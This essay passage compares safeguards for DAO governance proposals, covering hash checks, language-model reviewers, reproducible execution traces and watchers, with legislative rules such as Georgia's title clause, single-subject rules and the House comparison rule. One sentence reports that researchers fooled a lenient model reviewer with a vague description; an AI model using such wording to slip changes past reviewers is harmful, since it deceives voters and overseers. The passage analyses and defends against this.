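A blocking check stops a proposal until someone fixes the problem or overrides the result. A warning leaves the decision to voters. Neodyme observes that voters often skim the text or copy how others voted, so many would probably ignore a warning too.

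Blocking a proposal makes sense when it fails a check with a definite answer that anyone can recompute, such as a changed code hash, an address with no code, a broken spending limit or a failed proof. It makes less sense to block one based on a language model's opinion of its description, because about one in five of the model's flags was wrong in testing. Cai and colleagues intend their software to select proposals for human review, not to accept or reject them.

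A failed check could also do something in between, such as extend the timelock by a few days or raise the number of votes required. Cai and colleagues suggest making the required turnout for high-impact proposals depend on an audit.

A governance contract can compare hashes, but it can't run a language model. To make a language model's check binding, the contract would have to accept only proposals signed by an approved checker. The checker could then block any proposal, including one to replace the checker, so members need a way to override it that the proposer doesn't control. The override could require signatures from several named people outside the proposer's team, along with a public explanation. It could instead require a larger majority than usual.

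Nobody should be able to override a failed hash comparison, because the code at the address is no longer the code members approved. Members should vote on the new code instead. Secret bug fixes need a separate procedure, with outside auditors.

MakerDAO's guide *Auditing Executive Spells* relies on warnings. If a spell's source code isn't visible, the guide tells readers to treat the spell as potentially malicious, raise the alarm in the project's chat and urge people not to vote for it. It also tells them to compare a spell's standard functions with published templates and confirm that its list of changes contains everything they expect and nothing else.

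Some of the checks are exact. In the guide's example, a spell states a yearly fee of 9.5% as a growth factor per second, which a reader can recompute:

```
1.095^(1 / 31,536,000) = 1.000000002877801985...
```

The guide also tells readers to reject any spell whose action contract has variables that aren't marked as constant. The action runs with another contract's storage, so such a variable may not hold the value shown in the source code when the spell executes. Software could block a spell that fails either of these checks, but a person still has to judge whether the changes are the ones members expected.

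### Why the proposer shouldn't run the checks

A proposer's preview may not come from the submitted payload, as on Tally. Even if it does, the proposer could have chosen the one block at which the payload looks harmless. Cai and colleagues therefore define an execution trace as a record that any third party can reproduce from the payload and the same blockchain state.

An independent rerun at the same block should give an identical trace. If it doesn't, someone has altered the report or one of the tools has a fault. A rerun at a later block shows whether circumstances have changed. Using different software for the rerun helps, because a shared fault would produce the same wrong answer twice. This matters most when one tool both writes and simulates the payload. MakerDAO has such a tool for messages to the Solana blockchain, and an outside firm has reviewed it (Cantina, 2026).

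When a language model runs the check, its answers vary between runs, so a rerun that disagrees with the original isn't evidence of tampering. The checker should publish every answer along with the model and prompt, and a person should review any action on which the answers differ.

Watchers may have their own interests. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* describes how someone noticed an attempt to take the last $90,000 from Indexed Finance and demanded a share for keeping quiet. The attacker apparently refused, and the watcher alerted a former contributor, who warned his 30,000 followers. If the attacker had paid, members might not have found out in time. It is harder to buy the silence of several watchers, and a DAO can also reward reports.

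Alerts need a channel that an attacker can't switch off. At BuildFinance, the attacker disabled features of the community's chat server that would have alerted more members to the vote, then took about $470,000, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"*.

### Georgia's title clause and single-subject rules

Legislators also vote on long texts that they may not read, and some legislatures have adopted rules against hiding things in them. In January 1795, Georgia's legislature passed the Yazoo Act, which authorised the sale of some 40 million acres of western land to a group of companies for $500,000. Its title mentioned paying state troops and protecting frontier settlements. According to an earlier judge's account, quoted in the Georgia Supreme Court's *McFarlin v. Board of Drainage Commissioners* (1922), General James Jackson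 then urged the state to adopt a rule in its 1798 constitution that prohibited laws from containing anything that differed from their titles. Courts would treat the undisclosed part as void and keep the rest.

The clause might not have prevented the sale. According to one account in the ABA Journal, all but one of the legislators who voted for the sale held shares in the companies, so most of them presumably knew what they were approving. As at Beanstalk, the misleading description probably didn't decide the vote.

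Drafters also got around the clause easily by listing some of a law's purposes in its title and adding "and for other purposes", which the Georgia Supreme Court had ruled was allowed. In 1922 the court relied partly on that phrase to uphold new duties for county treasurers that the title didn't mention. The phrase resembles the vague sentence about "management responsibilities" that Cai and colleagues used to fool a lenient reviewer. Both would fail their requirement that high-risk actions have specific evidence.

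Many US states also limit each law or ballot measure to one subject. Kentucky General Assembly's *Section 51*, from 1891, adds a title rule and requires any amended text to be published in full. But "subject" has no exact meaning, as *The Single-Subject Rule* explains. A DAO would have the same difficulty. MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025) replaced a token conversion contract, launched staking and changed a debt limit, among other things. These changes could count as one subject, the upgrade, or as half a dozen.

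Critics object that this vagueness lets judges follow their politics. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), Hasen and Matsusaka report on 765 judicial votes from 1997 to 2006. In states that enforced the rule aggressively, a judge's party strongly predicted whether the judge would uphold a ballot initiative. They don't conclude that the judges deliberately followed their politics. Marshfield (2026) agrees that aggressive enforcement mostly leads judges to strike down initiatives they dislike, and argues that referendums separate bundled questions better than courts do.

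The wording of a measure also affects how judges vote. Gilbert's *Does Law Matter?* used surveys to count the subjects in ballot measures and found that judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the measure with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest. Ideology also predicted their votes, especially when the law was unclear. The two findings are compatible, since judges can respond to clear violations and still split along party lines over doubtful ones. But both studies measure how judges vote on ballot measures, so they provide little evidence about whether the rules make hidden provisions rarer in ordinary laws.

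Splitting everything up also makes compromise harder. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* argues that putting the parts of a compromise in one law makes the bargain easier to see. If a DAO's members agreed to fund two projects together but had to vote on them separately, one side could get its money and then vote against the other's project. Requiring the description to include a sentence for each action seems better than limiting the number of subjects, because reviewers can check it without defining what counts as a subject.

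### The House comparison rule and the 2025 budget bill

The US House of Representatives has required a kind of text diff since 1929. According to the House's *Deschler's Precedents*, a committee that approves a bill to amend a law must show deletions struck through and additions in italics. If this is missing, any member can object, and the objection can block the bill. In 1937, the Speaker upheld an objection and the bill went back to its committee.

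The rule had gaps that reviewers of DAO proposals would recognize. Until 1961, the comparison used the bill as first introduced, even if the committee had since rewritten it. In 1963, a bill set a new closing date for a memorial commission without specifically amending the law that contained the old date. The Speaker ruled that the committee didn't have to show this as a change.

The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House* explains that a bill's text can change again after it leaves committee. A 2017 rule, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*, therefore calls for an online comparison before the House considers a bill, and another document showing any changes made since committee. Software produces at least some of these comparisons. According to a notice on House Rules Committee Democrats' *Comparative Print*, nobody has reviewed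 that one for accuracy.

In May 2025, the House passed a 1,037-page budget bill by a single vote. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports that the final text appeared at 10:40 p.m., which left members about eight hours to read it. The bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it, then later said she hadn't known about this provision and would have voted no if she had. According to MeriTalk, she told a hearing she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security". Representative Mike Flood said the same about a limit on judges' power to punish people for contempt of court.

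Their accounts may be partly an excuse. A Democrat had raised the AI provision during the debate, and the contempt provision had left committee three weeks before the vote. Still, the House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-113* (2025) lists two relevant rules that the House was to waive. One requires a 72-hour wait after a committee publishes its text, and the other requires a comparison with existing law. The resolution the House adopted waived all objections based on such rules.

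The wait would probably have helped Greene more than the comparison would have. Under the provision, quoted by Nitzberg (2025) in *Marjorie Taylor Greene sounds alarm over AI provision*, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" certain laws. This reads as a new rule rather than an edit to an old one, so a comparison might not have marked it as a change to existing law.

The Senate acted as a later check, voting 99–1 in July to remove the AI provision, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports. Senators could delete one provision and keep the rest of the bill, but a DAO's veto holder can usually only cancel the whole proposal.

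The House rules failed in 2025 because the majority that wanted the bill could also waive the checks. Even a rule that requires a larger majority may not prevent this if a simple majority can waive it. The House normally needs a two-thirds vote to consider a resolution from its Rules Committee on the day the resolution arrives. In June 2026, it waived that requirement for a budget bill by 213 votes to 211, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H. Res. 1336* (2026). If a DAO wants a check to block proposals, its contract should require a larger majority to waive the check than to pass a proposal, and the same larger majority to change that requirement.
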